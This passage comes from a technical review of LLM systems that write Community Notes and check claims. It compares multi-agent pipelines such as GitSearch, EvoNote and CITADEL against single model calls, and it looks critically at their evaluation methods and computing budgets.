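GitSearch ran months after the posts appeared, so its search could find pages that were not available to volunteers at the time. A post from July 2025 claimed that Democrats had voted for the US government to publish child sexual abuse images. According to the human note, the vote was on an amendment by Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, who had said the Justice Department would protect victims' identities. GitSearch's note instead described the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which bars the release of such material, and linked to a September entry in the Congressional Record and a November report from PBS.

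The final Act's prohibitions don't establish what the July amendment would have allowed. One existing note had claimed that the original wording was looser and that its authors later changed it. GitSearch's gap call identified this and gave the highest priority to finding and comparing both versions. The article never compared them, and no step in the pipeline checked whether the search had answered the listed questions. The evaluator gave GitSearch's note 5 out of 5 and the human note 4.

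The single call could search just as late, so the timing mainly gives GitSearch an advantage over people. Singh and colleagues ran the single call on two dates, and its scores barely changed. It is unclear from these results how either system would handle a claim about an event from the same morning, when few reliable pages exist.

### Where GitSearch does badly

GitSearch scores best on posts that contradict themselves or make a clear claim without a source, where the judge gave it more than 3.8 out of 5 for finding the main claim. On posts with vague references, it got 3.27 for finding the main claim and only 1.91 for agreeing with the facts in the human note. Singh and colleagues also found it less reliable when it had to reconstruct a conversation or a sequence of events that the post doesn't describe.

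In one such post, a user asked whether "Tucker" (the commentator Tucker Carlson) hadn't said that "this" doesn't exist and that he would use nuclear weapons on Iran if it did. The post doesn't say what "this" was. One existing note mentioned an unnamed document, and another mentioned *moharebeh*, an offence under Iranian law that roughly means waging war. The gap call gave top priority to identifying the document, but the search never found it. GitSearch then treated "this" as *moharebeh* and wrote a note saying that Carlson had never denied its existence, which may rebut a claim the post didn't make.

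Abstaining would have been much better, but GitSearch has no step that can abstain. The test also did not penalize writing a note on every post, because all 488 posts already had a Rated Helpful note.

The single call sometimes did better than GitSearch. For a post claiming that Donald Trump had never used the word "enigma", the evaluator ranked the human note first, the single call's second and GitSearch's third. GitSearch's note was correct but ranked last because it gave fewer examples of him using the word.

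### EvoNote: a search loop that keeps lessons

Unlike GitSearch, Fu and colleagues' system, EvoNote, has a record of how earlier attempts went. They tested it on 1,200 health posts, 400 each of text, image and video. Half of the posts had a human note that raters had found Helpful, and half had one they had found Not Helpful. Other models first turn each image or video into a written caption, and then four agents take turns.

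The claim analyser reads the post and writes a brief that lists the claims to check, the questions to answer and the evidence to look for. The note writer works from this brief in a loop of at most 15 steps, with up to 5 searches and 12 page visits, and it can abstain instead of writing a note. If the note is too long, the writer gets up to five attempts to shorten it.

A reviewing agent then grades the whole attempt, including the searches, on whether the note is understandable, meaningful, usable and trustworthy. Finally, a memory agent turns the review into short lessons, each with a trigger, a strategy and the stage where it applies. In one lesson, the trigger is a post that calls vaccines "experimental", and the strategy is to check the trial phases and the difference between emergency authorisation and full approval. Before each step, the program retrieves the four lessons whose triggers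 share the most words with the current situation. EvoNote built up 4,277 lessons over the test.

Each note had to fit the length limit and then pass the relevance, correctness and helpfulness tests from CrowdNotes+. The last column below comes from a separate comparison with the human note on the same post, in which ties count as half.

| System | Fits the length limit | Also relevant and correct | Passes everything | Preferred to the human note |
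|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one call with search | 41% | 29% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one call with search | 65% | 54% | 50% | 75% |
| Grok 4.3, one call with search | 99% | 76% | 69% | 77% |
| CrowdNotes+ | 100% | 77% | 65% | 69% |
| DeepResearch, a single search agent | 97% | 78% | 72% | 78% |
| EvoNote without memory or claim analyser | 100% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| EvoNote without memory | 100% | 80% | 72% | 84% |
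| EvoNote with a frozen memory | 100% | 81% | 73% | 85% |
| EvoNote | 100% | 89% | 81% | 90% |
| Human notes | 100% | 54% | 38% | – |

Fu and colleagues' headline result is that EvoNote's notes were preferred to human notes 89.6% of the time (rounded to 90% in the last column). Raters on X had already rejected half of those human notes, and the preference for EvoNote fell to 74.1% where the human note passed every test. The 89.6% does not come from a head-to-head test against a single call, so a comparison with Grok 4.3 has to use the column for passing every test, where EvoNote leads by 81% to 69%.

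The single calls had several handicaps. They ran on different models from EvoNote, which uses MedGemma-27B, and Fu and colleagues switched off the reasoning modes of Grok and Gemini. Each call also had only one attempt to meet the length limit. GPT-4.1 exceeded the limit on 59% of posts, so it could not have scored above 41%. Of the Gemini notes that fit, 77% passed every check, close to EvoNote's 81%. Those notes may have been on easier posts, but a retry for length would clearly have closed much of the gap.

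### What the parts of EvoNote contribute

The versions of EvoNote with parts removed make a cleaner comparison, since the model, tools and search limits stay the same. The plain loop, with neither memory nor claim analyser, passed every test 67% of the time. CrowdNotes+, run as a fixed chain on the same model, did so 65% of the time. That difference is too small to mean much, so letting the agent choose its own next step did little by itself.

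Adding the claim analyser raised the share of relevant and correct notes from 74% to 80%. This is probably the best evidence in either study that a separate step can improve something close to accuracy, although "correct" here means that the note represents its sources properly. Both this system and GitSearch gain from working out what to look for before they search. Neither study tested a single agent told to plan its own search, which might work equally well.

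Memory added about nine points more when it kept growing during the test, but only about one when it was built from a small set of earlier posts and then frozen. The growing memory supplies extra information that an agent working alone could also use. On the 38 posts with no similar predecessor, EvoNote did exactly as well with memory as without it, as one would expect if the lessons carry over between similar claims, though 38 posts is a small group.

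Fu and colleagues ran every experiment once and didn't equalise computing across the systems. EvoNote took 113 seconds per post on average, CrowdNotes+ took 46 and DeepResearch took 153. DeepResearch, a single agent that could make up to 128 tool calls, performed about as well as the two-agent EvoNote without memory, though it ran on a different model.

EvoNote's evidence was less exposed to hindsight than GitSearch's because Fu and colleagues restricted searches to pages that existed when the human wrote their note. The single calls received this restriction as an instruction in the prompt, which a model can get wrong, so any leak of later pages would have favoured the single calls.

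EvoNote also ran on 300 later posts whose human notes were still at Needs More Ratings, starting with the memory it had accumulated. Its notes passed every test on 82% of the posts, compared with 66% for CrowdNotes+ and 52% for Grok 4.3. Grok again failed the length test, this time on 22% of its notes.

### How far to trust the judge

The preference figures depend on a GPT-4.1 judge. To validate it, Fu and colleagues showed three annotators 100 pairs of notes, one by EvoNote and one by a person, in random order and without labels. The judge agreed with the annotators' majority on 91 pairs. This is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because the annotators preferred EvoNote's note in 95 pairs, and a judge that always chose EvoNote would have matched them on all 95.

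In all nine disagreements, the judge chose the human note and the annotators chose EvoNote's, so there is no sign that the judge favours EvoNote over people. But nobody checked the judge on closer comparisons, such as EvoNote against Grok or against cut-down versions of itself. In another audit, the annotators approved 98 of 100 verdicts, but they could see the judge's reasoning.

Another problem with the criteria is that the judge compares notes on whether they are understandable, meaningful, usable and trustworthy, the same four qualities on which EvoNote's reviewing agent grades every attempt. EvoNote is therefore tuned to the judge's criteria, while the prompt for the single calls asks only for a factual, neutral note. Nearly a third of the lessons about writing tell the writer to add a safe next step, such as consulting a professional, which the judge rewards. It's unclear how many readers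 on X want medical advice in a 280-character note.

The pass rates are less vulnerable to this because the tests for relevance, correctness and helpfulness use other criteria. EvoNote still has the highest pass rates, but by a smaller margin.

Real raters have favored AI notes less strongly than offline judges have. Li and Bakker compared scores on X for notes by their system and by people on the same posts. The AI note scored higher in 52.3% of pairs, or 46.4% when every post counted equally. Their pipeline is simpler than EvoNote's and covers many topics, so these results don't directly measure EvoNote's performance, but it would be very surprising if raters in live use preferred its notes to human notes 90% of the time.

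### XNote: real photographs with false stories

EvoNote works well enough with image captions. Annotators found 95% of a sample of the captions accurate, and the system did worse when MedGemma processed the images directly. That version produced no usable note for 63 of 400 image posts even after automatic repairs, most often because the note lacked evidence.

But an accurate caption can still miss the deception, because many misleading posts use a real photograph and lie about when, where or why it was taken. *XNote* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,088 such posts from X, each with its Community Note. The false part was most often the event (69% of posts), the time (57%) or the people involved (57%), and these errors are rarely detectable from the picture alone. For comparison, the paper added 1,088 genuine images with text from news articles.

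They tested five open models that can process images, each with at most 8 billion parameters, along with GPT-5 and SNIFFER, an older system built to detect this kind of deception. Each ran once without evidence and once with it. For the open models, a program looked up each image with Google's reverse image search, summarised up to ten of the pages where the image appeared, and put the summaries in the prompt. GPT-5 used its own web search, and SNIFFER ran a reverse image search.

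Ma and colleagues measured accuracy, the share of posts that the model correctly labelled as misleading or not, and word overlap between the model's note and the human note. They scored overlap with ROUGE-L, a standard measure from 0 to 1 of how many words two texts share in the same order.

| Model | Accuracy without evidence | Accuracy with evidence | Word overlap without evidence | Word overlap with evidence |
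|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 80% | 0.133 | 0.151 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 80% | 73% | 0.108 | 0.123 |
| NVILA | 78% | 70% | 0.122 | 0.126 |
| Gemma-3 | 71% | 68% | 0.130 | 0.132 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 66% | 64% | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-VL | 65% | 66% | 0.130 | 0.135 |
| SNIFFER | 58% | 56% | 0.080 | 0.080 |

Evidence lowered accuracy for every model except Qwen3-VL, which without evidence had labelled about 81% of posts as misleading when only half were. Ma and colleagues blame noisy or irrelevant search results. In one of their examples, a post from August 2023 asked whether a photo of a beam of light came from just before the Hawaii fires. According to the Community Note, the photo shows a SpaceX rocket launch in 2019. The retrieved summary covers two viral images, one probably a cold-weather light effect in Michigan and the other a SpaceX launch, and dates both to 2018. It doesn't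 identify which image is in the post, and a model that trusted it could easily choose the wrong explanation or the wrong year.

The detection scores may also overstate how well the models detect misleading posts, because the misleading examples are social media posts and the genuine ones come from news articles. A model could do fairly well by recognising the style of the text, without any information about the picture. If so, retrieved pages would distract the model from a shortcut that works only in this dataset.

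When models wrote notes, evidence slightly improved their word-overlap scores, but these scores are a poor guide to quality. In January 2025 a post labelled a photo as the president and first lady of "#FreeSyria". The man was Ahmed al-Sharaa, Syria's leader, and the woman was a poet from a delegation he had met. Without evidence, Qwen3-VL wrongly denied that either person was a recognised Syrian official. With the search results, it correctly identified the woman as a poet but gave no link. GPT-5 with web search got the facts right and linked to a fact-check. The three notes differ little in word overlap, although a reader would see that the first is false, the second is unsourced and the third is good.

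The open models were small even when Ma and colleagues tested them, and GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, so the absolute scores are out of date. The finding that evidence can make results worse may hold for longer, because it depends on what the search returns as well as on the model. Filtering out pages about other images might fix much of the problem, but Ma and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test a multi-step pipeline, so XNote is more relevant to retrieval than to splitting the task into steps.

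The table sets these experiments beside two earlier ones on notes, and lists what else differed between the systems in each comparison.

| Comparison | What varied | What stayed the same | What the researchers measured | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GitSearch*: pipeline or single call | Three calls with a list of gaps, or one call | Model, one call with search, rules for the note | Evaluators' ratings on 100 posts, a model judge's scores on 488 | Total calls, and access to existing notes |
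| Fu and colleagues: with or without the claim analyser | A planning step before the search | Model, tools, search limits | Model judges' verdicts on 1,200 posts | One extra call |
| Fu and colleagues: with or without memory | Lessons from earlier posts | Model, tools, search limits | Model judges' verdicts on 1,200 posts | Information from earlier attempts |
| Fu and colleagues: EvoNote or single calls | The whole system | Posts and tests | Model judges' verdicts on 1,200 posts | Model, reasoning mode, computing, retries for length |
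| Ma and colleagues: with or without evidence | Retrieved pages in the prompt | Model, posts | Detection accuracy, word overlap with human notes | Nothing by design, but the test posts differ in style by label |
| Wu and colleagues: CrowdNotes+ with parts removed | Varied queries, or rounds of selection | Model, posts, length limit | Model judges' verdicts | Number of calls |
| De and colleagues: jury's choice or a random candidate | How the pipeline picks the final note | Candidates from the same pipeline | Preferences of 20 people | Extra computing for the jury |

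## Experiments on role splitting, debate and critique in fact-checking

The experiments on whole notes mostly measured accuracy, sourcing and style together. Research on automated fact-checking often measures only whether an explanation is faithful to its evidence, meaning that it neither distorts the evidence nor adds to it. Faithfulness is nearly the same as citation support. The main difference is that researchers often give the model its evidence, so a bad search can't cause errors.

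### Two debaters, a judge and a refiner

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, tried to reduce such errors by adding roles. Their system, MADR (Multi-Agent Debate Refinement), receives a claim, the evidence and the correct verdict, and only has to explain the verdict. It runs on GPT-3.5-Turbo, so its numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

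```
draft = explain(claim, evidence, verdict)            # 1 call
a, b  = each debater's list of errors in the draft   # 2 calls
repeat up to N times:
    if the judge finds that a and b agree: stop      # 1 call
    a, b = each debater's list, revised after reading the other's   # 2 calls
final = refine(draft, a and b together)              # 1 call
```

The debaters look for nine types of error. Six involve garbling or inventing names, events or descriptions. The other three are faulty reasoning, overgeneralisation and irrelevant evidence. According to the paper, only one debater is given this list, so that each may notice what the other misses, but the prompts in the appendix give it to both. A debate that ends after one exchange takes eight model calls.

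In the paper's worked example, a claim credits the comedian Jeff Foxworthy with a list of jokes, and the fact-checkers found no credible evidence that he wrote it. One debater complained that the draft was too definite in saying that no such evidence exists, so the refiner added "as of now". The other complained that the draft said the claim suggests Foxworthy wrote the list. The draft was accurate on this point, but the refiner inserted "falsely". Neither change makes the explanation noticeably more faithful.

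The baselines were good because they all used the same model and evidence, and the simplest was a single call to the model. Kim and colleagues ran every method on 445 political claims, scored the results with GPT-4 Turbo, and had crowd workers check 20 explanations from each method for errors.

| Method | GPT-4 Turbo's score out of 5 (range over four scoring methods) | Faithful explanations, according to people | Errors that people found |
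|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 4.70–4.92 | 4 of 20 | 25 |
| Reasoning first, then the explanation | 4.76–4.96 | 1 of 20 | 42 |
| One agent that revises its own draft | 4.70–4.89 | 4 of 20 | 32 |
| MADR | 4.82–4.99 | 6 of 20 | 17 |

MADR's lead over the single call is two explanations, which could easily be chance. The drop from 25 errors to 17 is more encouraging, but the paper reports no significance test for it, and MADR made at least five calls for each baseline call. The agent that revised its own draft made more errors than the single call, which Kim and colleagues attribute to imprecise feedback.

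GPT-4 Turbo gave every method nearly full marks, while people judged at least 14 of each method's 20 explanations unfaithful. Kim and colleagues compared the two sets of judgments with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, and got values between 0.008 and 0.150. Even the highest value, which came from scoring one sentence at a time with the list of error types in the prompt, shows almost no relation. MADR's first place on two of the four automatic scores is therefore very weak evidence that its explanations are more faithful.

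### Can debate add anything?

In MADR, the debaters read the same evidence as the writer. There is a theoretical reason to expect little from such an exchange. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models agents that update their beliefs, by the rules of probability, after reading one another's answers. Under the model's assumptions, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value:

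$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{i,t+1} \mid \text{the debate so far}\,] = p_{i,t}$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the probability that agent $i$ gives to the correct answer after round $t$. If an agent gives it 60%, the next round may move the agent to 80% or 40%. If the two moves are equally likely, the average is still 60%, so debate changes individual agents' beliefs without making them more accurate on average.

Voting, however, helps when the agents' errors are independent enough. *Debate or Vote* attributes most of the improvement in debate systems to voting, and its experiments support the martingale result. Its appendix covers a more general case in which beliefs can drift in one direction, so the theorem doesn't rule out every gain from debate.

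The theorem fits note writing poorly for two reasons. First, paragraphs are much harder to vote on than verdicts, because no two drafts will have the same wording. Second, a critic that looks for errors isn't choosing between answers. A model may spot an unsupported date in a finished draft more reliably than it avoids writing one. MADR's lower error count is consistent with this, but 20 explanations are too few to establish it.

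The stronger reply is that the agents in the theorem learn only from each other, so the theorem doesn't apply to a critic that has read something new. Ao and colleagues' framework implies that the new page is what matters, and that the agent that fetches it doesn't have to be a critic.

### A critic that sends out for evidence

CITADEL is a system built around a critic that asks for new evidence. It entered the 2025 DRAGUN track of TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US standards agency NIST. According to Zhang, Smucker and Clarke's *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*, each entry wrote reports of up to 250 words on 30 news articles, one per article, to help readers decide how far to trust them. Each sentence could cite up to three passages from a fixed collection of about 114 million.

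NIST's assessors first researched each article themselves, sometimes for hours, and wrote the questions and short answers that a good report should cover. For a Verge article about Epic Games suing Apple, one question was what The Verge is. Essential questions were worth four points, useful ones two and background ones one. A report's score was the share of the available points it earned, with half credit for partial answers. Scores near 1 were not achievable because the assessors could use the whole web and the systems could not.

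In *CITADEL*, Seredensky, Iddings and Small describe a loop with two main agents, both running on GPT-4.1. The generator writes a first draft from the article alone, with no citations. The evaluator grades the draft on seven criteria and writes follow-up questions about what is missing. Several search agents look for answers, and the generator revises the draft using their findings. For an article about Hawaiian pizza, the evaluator gave the first draft 5 out of 5 for accuracy and 2 for citations. One of its questions was how the restaurant that invented the pizza had marketed it. Over eight rounds, the evaluator typically asks 20 to 40 questions.

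The scores below come from Zhang and colleagues, and most of the descriptions from NIST's *Runs*, a catalogue of the entries.

| Entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Organisers' starter kit: agents search until they have enough evidence, then write (GPT-4.1) | 0.230 |
| CITADEL, eight rounds | 0.218 |
| CITADEL, three rounds | 0.212 |
| CITADEL, five rounds | 0.201 |
| Questions first, then answers from retrieved passages, with no critique | 0.158 |
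| Organisers' run on gpt-oss-120b | 0.150 |
| Starter kit on Qwen2.5-7B | 0.110 |
| The same, with half of the first queries taken from a critique of the article | 0.098 |
| Report written first with open web search, then matched to the collection | 0.097 |
| CITADEL, one round | 0.067 |
| One pass by a small model (five entries) | 0.005 |

Seredensky and colleagues attribute much of their success to critique, but the extra rounds that raised the score from 0.067 to 0.212 also brought in most of the evidence. The one-round run had at most one batch of searches, and in the trace the team published, the first draft had no outside evidence. Further critique after the third round made no clear difference, and the top four entries aren't significantly different from one another.

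The five single-pass entries are also a poor control. They came from one team, used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and often returned the prompt instead of a report. A fair control would have given GPT-4.1 CITADEL's final passages and asked it to write the report in one call, but no entry did this.

The choice of model mattered a great deal. The same design scored 0.230, 0.150 and 0.110 on three different models, assuming the gpt-oss-120b run used the starter kit, as seems likely. However, the team with the smallest model also changed the prompts and limited the number of rounds. That team tried guiding its searches with several kinds of criticism, including a made-up article arguing that the original was false. These runs scored from 0.079 to 0.123, compared with 0.110 without criticism, so criticism didn't consistently help.

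New evidence also doesn't help if the report doesn't reflect it. One article presented quantum computers as an immediate threat to Bitcoin. CITADEL retrieved passages explaining that they posed no practical risk in the near term, yet its report still presented the threat as urgent. The evaluator, which ran on the same model as the generator, did not prevent this.

DRAGUN's main score measures coverage, so it is a weak indicator of faithfulness. No entry scored above 0.025 on a separate score for contradicting the assessors' answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the systems' main weakness was missing the important questions. This fits the results of *GitSearch* and EvoNote, where the gains came largely from working out what to look for.

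The organisers also built an automatic judge, which ranked the report entries almost as the human assessors did (Kendall's tau 0.872), according to *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026). It probably did so much better than MADR's judge partly because it compares each report with specific answers that people wrote, while MADR's judge had to assess faithfulness on its own. It also had an easier task, since it ranked whole systems over 30 articles and some of the systems were plainly broken.

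### Pipelines that find their own evidence

*Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (Trinh, Nguyen and Hy, 2025) divides fact-checking among four agents. The first splits a claim into simple statements and drops unverifiable ones, such as opinions. The second writes search queries for each statement. The third searches Google, discards results from publishers with poor accuracy ratings or strong political bias, and extracts passages from the full text of the best remaining page. The fourth gives a verdict and an explanation.

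They tested the four-agent system with GPT-4o-mini on 100 claims from each of three datasets, which they divided into seven settings. They measured macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights each possible verdict equally. Averaged over the settings, the four agents scored 0.62, compared with 0.49 for a single call and 0.58 for FOLK, an older pipeline that reads only search snippets. The gain over FOLK is about 6%, although the paper's headline figure is 12.3%. The paper also reports that its system was best in six of the seven settings, but its table shows five.

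The single call had no search tool, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of four roles from the benefit of evidence. Another result suggests that evidence mattered more. When the second agent wrote only one query per statement, the system scored 0.472 on claims that take two steps to verify and 0.462 on scientific claims, below the single call's 0.521 and 0.497. With three queries, the system's scores rose to 0.600 and 0.770. On Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, the four agents did worse than one call in all seven settings. Most of their scores were around 0.33, which is what a system gets by giving every claim in a balanced set the same verdict.

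Trinh and colleagues had GPT-4 rank the explanations from four systems, and it placed their system's first in five of seven settings. No people rated the explanations, and the ranking did not include those from the single call.

In *RW-Post*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) did have people rate explanations. RW-Post is a dataset of social media posts with images, each linked to the evidence in an article by the fact-checking site Snopes. AgentFact, the pipeline built for it, has five agents that plan the check, search for text, trace the image, reason over the evidence and write the explanation. The process repeats if confidence is low. Three annotators scored explanations for 40 posts without knowing which system had written them. In the table, 1 is the best possible score.

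| Criterion | LEMMA | AgentFact | Explanation drawn from Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning has no unsupported steps | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Evidence is real, relevant and properly used | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Explanation justifies the verdict | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

The differences between AgentFact and LEMMA are far too large to be due to chance, even with 40 posts. LEMMA is also a pipeline, and it ran on the same GPT-4o-mini with the same search service, so the result shows that one way of organising the work produced more faithful explanations than another. Annotators did not rate explanations from a single model call, so their ratings do not show whether either pipeline improves on one.

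Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini alone on verdicts. It was right 31% of the time with only the text of the post, and 85% with the dataset's evidence. AgentFact, which searched the web, was right 58% of the time. Comparing the 85% and 58% results favours GPT-4o-mini, because Snopes had already found the right pages for it, while AgentFact could not use fact-checking sites or anything published after the fact-check. The results do show how much a verdict depends on the evidence. The experiment lacks a control that gives AgentFact's search results to a model in a single call.

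Removing one part at a time from an earlier version of AgentFact supports the same conclusion. Accuracy was 57.0% for the full system, 52.7% without the planner, 53.4% without the image agent and 54.1% without the step that selects useful evidence. It fell to 37.3% without the text search.

GPT-4o-mini recognised 49% of the unproven claims without evidence but only 31% with it, which is a bad sign for a note writer that should abstain when the evidence is weak.

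A correct verdict can also come with a poor explanation. One post claimed that a photo showed 26 corrupt politicians in China shortly before their execution. AgentFact correctly called this false, but its evidence was a stock-photo search page about death row inmates and a general article on China's anti-corruption campaign. Snopes had traced the photo to a 2004 sentencing rally in Wenzhou. In another case, AgentFact rejected a genuine photo of Bono, Paul McCartney and Freddie Mercury together at Live Aid because it found no report that they had performed together. Young's filter against notes asserting that something didn't happen targets this kind of mistake.

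### Splitting a claim before checking it

Trinh and colleagues' first agent splits every claim into parts, a common step in fact-checking systems. The step is meant to catch claims that are only partly true. In the invented claim "HEK 293 came from a fetus, a flavour company used it in research, and the cells are in your food," only the first two parts are true. A model that judges the whole claim at once may find so much support for them that it overlooks the third. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes this problem, and an error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that claims left whole were sometimes accepted on partial evidence.

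The rule for combining the verdicts also matters. With a majority vote, the invented claim would pass by two parts to one. *CREDENCE* describes a stricter rule that rejects the whole claim if any part is false, though the paper also mentions a majority vote. However, if a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true statements and its errors are independent, the strict rule will reject 19% of true claims that have four parts.

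Splitting claims into smaller parts before checking them has had mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested GPT-4 on whole and split claims with the same documents. Splitting hardly changed accuracy but made checking two to four times as expensive. Two studies of claims about numbers reached opposite findings. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting raised macro F1 by 31.6%, although some errors came from splitting too finely or not enough. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting made verdicts worse because some sub-questions concerned side issues and distracted the model. That study also found splitting redundant when the model could make several attempts at the whole claim, since the attempts already covered its different aspects. Stronger reasoning models may therefore need splitting less. Claims also contain different numbers of facts, as *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim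 Verification* (2025) points out, so a fixed rule for splitting is likely to suit only some of them.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation for the conflict. They split 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 parts and had three PhD students mark the sentences in news articles that settled each part. They then gave the claims to Qwen3-14B in three forms: the whole claim with all its evidence, the parts with all the evidence repeated after each, and the parts with only the matching sentences after each.

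Splitting a claim helped significantly only when each part had its own matching evidence. Repeating all the evidence after every part didn't help and often made the verdicts worse, including on two further datasets of general and COVID-19 claims. Akhter and colleagues report that an earlier analysis by Hu and colleagues (2024) also found that the effect depends on how evidence is attached to each part.

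The experiment uses the right control, in which the same model judges the unsplit claim in one call, using the articles from which the students picked their sentences. The split versions also fit into one prompt, so any benefit came from how the evidence was organised, without an extra agent. But people chose the matching sentences, and in the most favourable version they also gave the model a verdict on each part, which reveals much of the answer. A pipeline has to do both itself. CrowdNotes+ matches passages by similarity of meaning, and its note about Fauci shows that a similar passage can lack the fact the note needs.

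When a model supplied the verdicts on the parts, a wrong "true" or "false" did more damage to the final verdict than a cautious "unverified". A checker in a note pipeline could apply this by testing each statement in the draft against the passage behind it and marking the statement "unverified" when the passage doesn't settle it. The pipeline could then search again for that statement or drop it from the note.

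## Comparisons with equal computing budgets on other tasks

Most of the fact-checking pipelines above made more model calls than the systems they were compared with, and some also searched more. Extra computing can raise accuracy without any division of labour, because a model may do better by reasoning for longer, reading more pages, or answering several times and taking the most common answer. An equal-budget comparison controls for this by giving the single call and the pipeline the same amount of computing. Researchers have run several such comparisons, mostly on tasks quite unlike writing notes.

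Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) reports that a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. One question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The 90.2% is presumably a relative gain, such as a rise from 40% to 76%, but the post doesn't give the underlying scores.

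The post also says that single agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. These figures describe typical use, not the research test. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens, and that separate agents let a system use more tokens than one agent's context can hold. The post gives no score for a single agent with the team's token budget, so it can't show how much dividing the work added.

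### Equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela gave every system the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. An invented example is "In which country was the founder of the company that bought Senomyx born?" They used only the four-step questions from MuSiQue. The models had no documents or search tool, so they had to answer from memory. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

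The single agent used its whole allowance in one call. In the sequential pipeline, a planner broke the question into steps, and a separate agent handled each step with an equal share of the allowance. Each agent received the question, the plan and the earlier agents' output. An aggregator then gave the final answer. The other four designs were parallel agents on independent subtasks, agents with set roles (two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic), a debate between two agents, and an ensemble of separate attempts with a judge. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and two question sets.

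| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.342 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.396 | 0.417 | 0.420 | 0.411 |
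| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

The single agent had the best average at budgets of 500 tokens or more. Its lead over the sequential pipeline was small at 500 tokens, but at 1,000 it was ahead for every model on both question sets.

The pipelines' apparent advantage at 100 tokens comes mostly from Gemini, which can exceed its thinking budget. With a nominal 100 tokens on FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported use was 84 tokens as a single agent and 281 as a sequential pipeline. The pipeline led by nearly 13 points averaged over the two Gemini models, and by two points on the two open models, where the limit was strict. Tran and Kiela add that 100 tokens is too few for useful reasoning in either design.

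The budgets were also only upper limits, and the single agent often stopped early. With 10,000 tokens allowed, Qwen3 answered 26.3% of the FRAMES questions correctly both as a single agent, using 1,307 thinking tokens on average, and as an ensemble, using 5,571. The multi-agent designs therefore used far more computing to reach the near-ties in the bottom row. Prompts didn't count towards the budget, which also favoured designs with many calls.

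To see where the systems went wrong, Tran and Kiela compared the single agent and the sequential pipeline on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The single agent alone answered 124 correctly, and the pipeline alone answered 72. The pipeline's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent missed, but more often the reasoning drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the pipeline's reasoning but not in its final answer. The same happened to the single agent in 9 of the 72.

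Changing the prompt sometimes improved scores more than changing the design. Tran and Kiela prompted the single agent to list the question's ambiguities and choose between interpretations before answering. On MuSiQue with a 1,000-token limit, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 33.1% to 35.4%, while the sequential pipeline scored 28.7%. The prompt did not reliably help the open models, but the Gemini result suggests that a single call could do some of the planning that helped *GitSearch* and EvoNote.

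They also tested a prediction of the data processing argument, that a pipeline can outperform a single agent that reads its context badly. They let Qwen3 reason for up to 1,000 tokens, damaged the reasoning text, and had the model answer from what was left.

| Damage to the reasoning | Single agent | Sequential pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3% | 21.7% |
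| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The pipeline did better than the single agent only when most of the reasoning was unreadable. Irrelevant sentences barely affected the single agent. They most resemble a note writer's usual problem, a search that returns pages about something else, but they were inserted into the model's own reasoning, so the test doesn't show how either system copes with misleading web pages.

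A single agent's advantage may also shrink as models improve. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% as a single agent and 48.9% as a sequential pipeline.

### How finely to divide a task

Tran and Kiela's planner chose a new set of steps for each question. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, instead fixed the steps and varied how many workers shared them. The task was to work out the value-added tax on 40 invented cross-border sales in five steps: classify the goods or services, find the country whose rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the buyer or the seller accounts for the tax.

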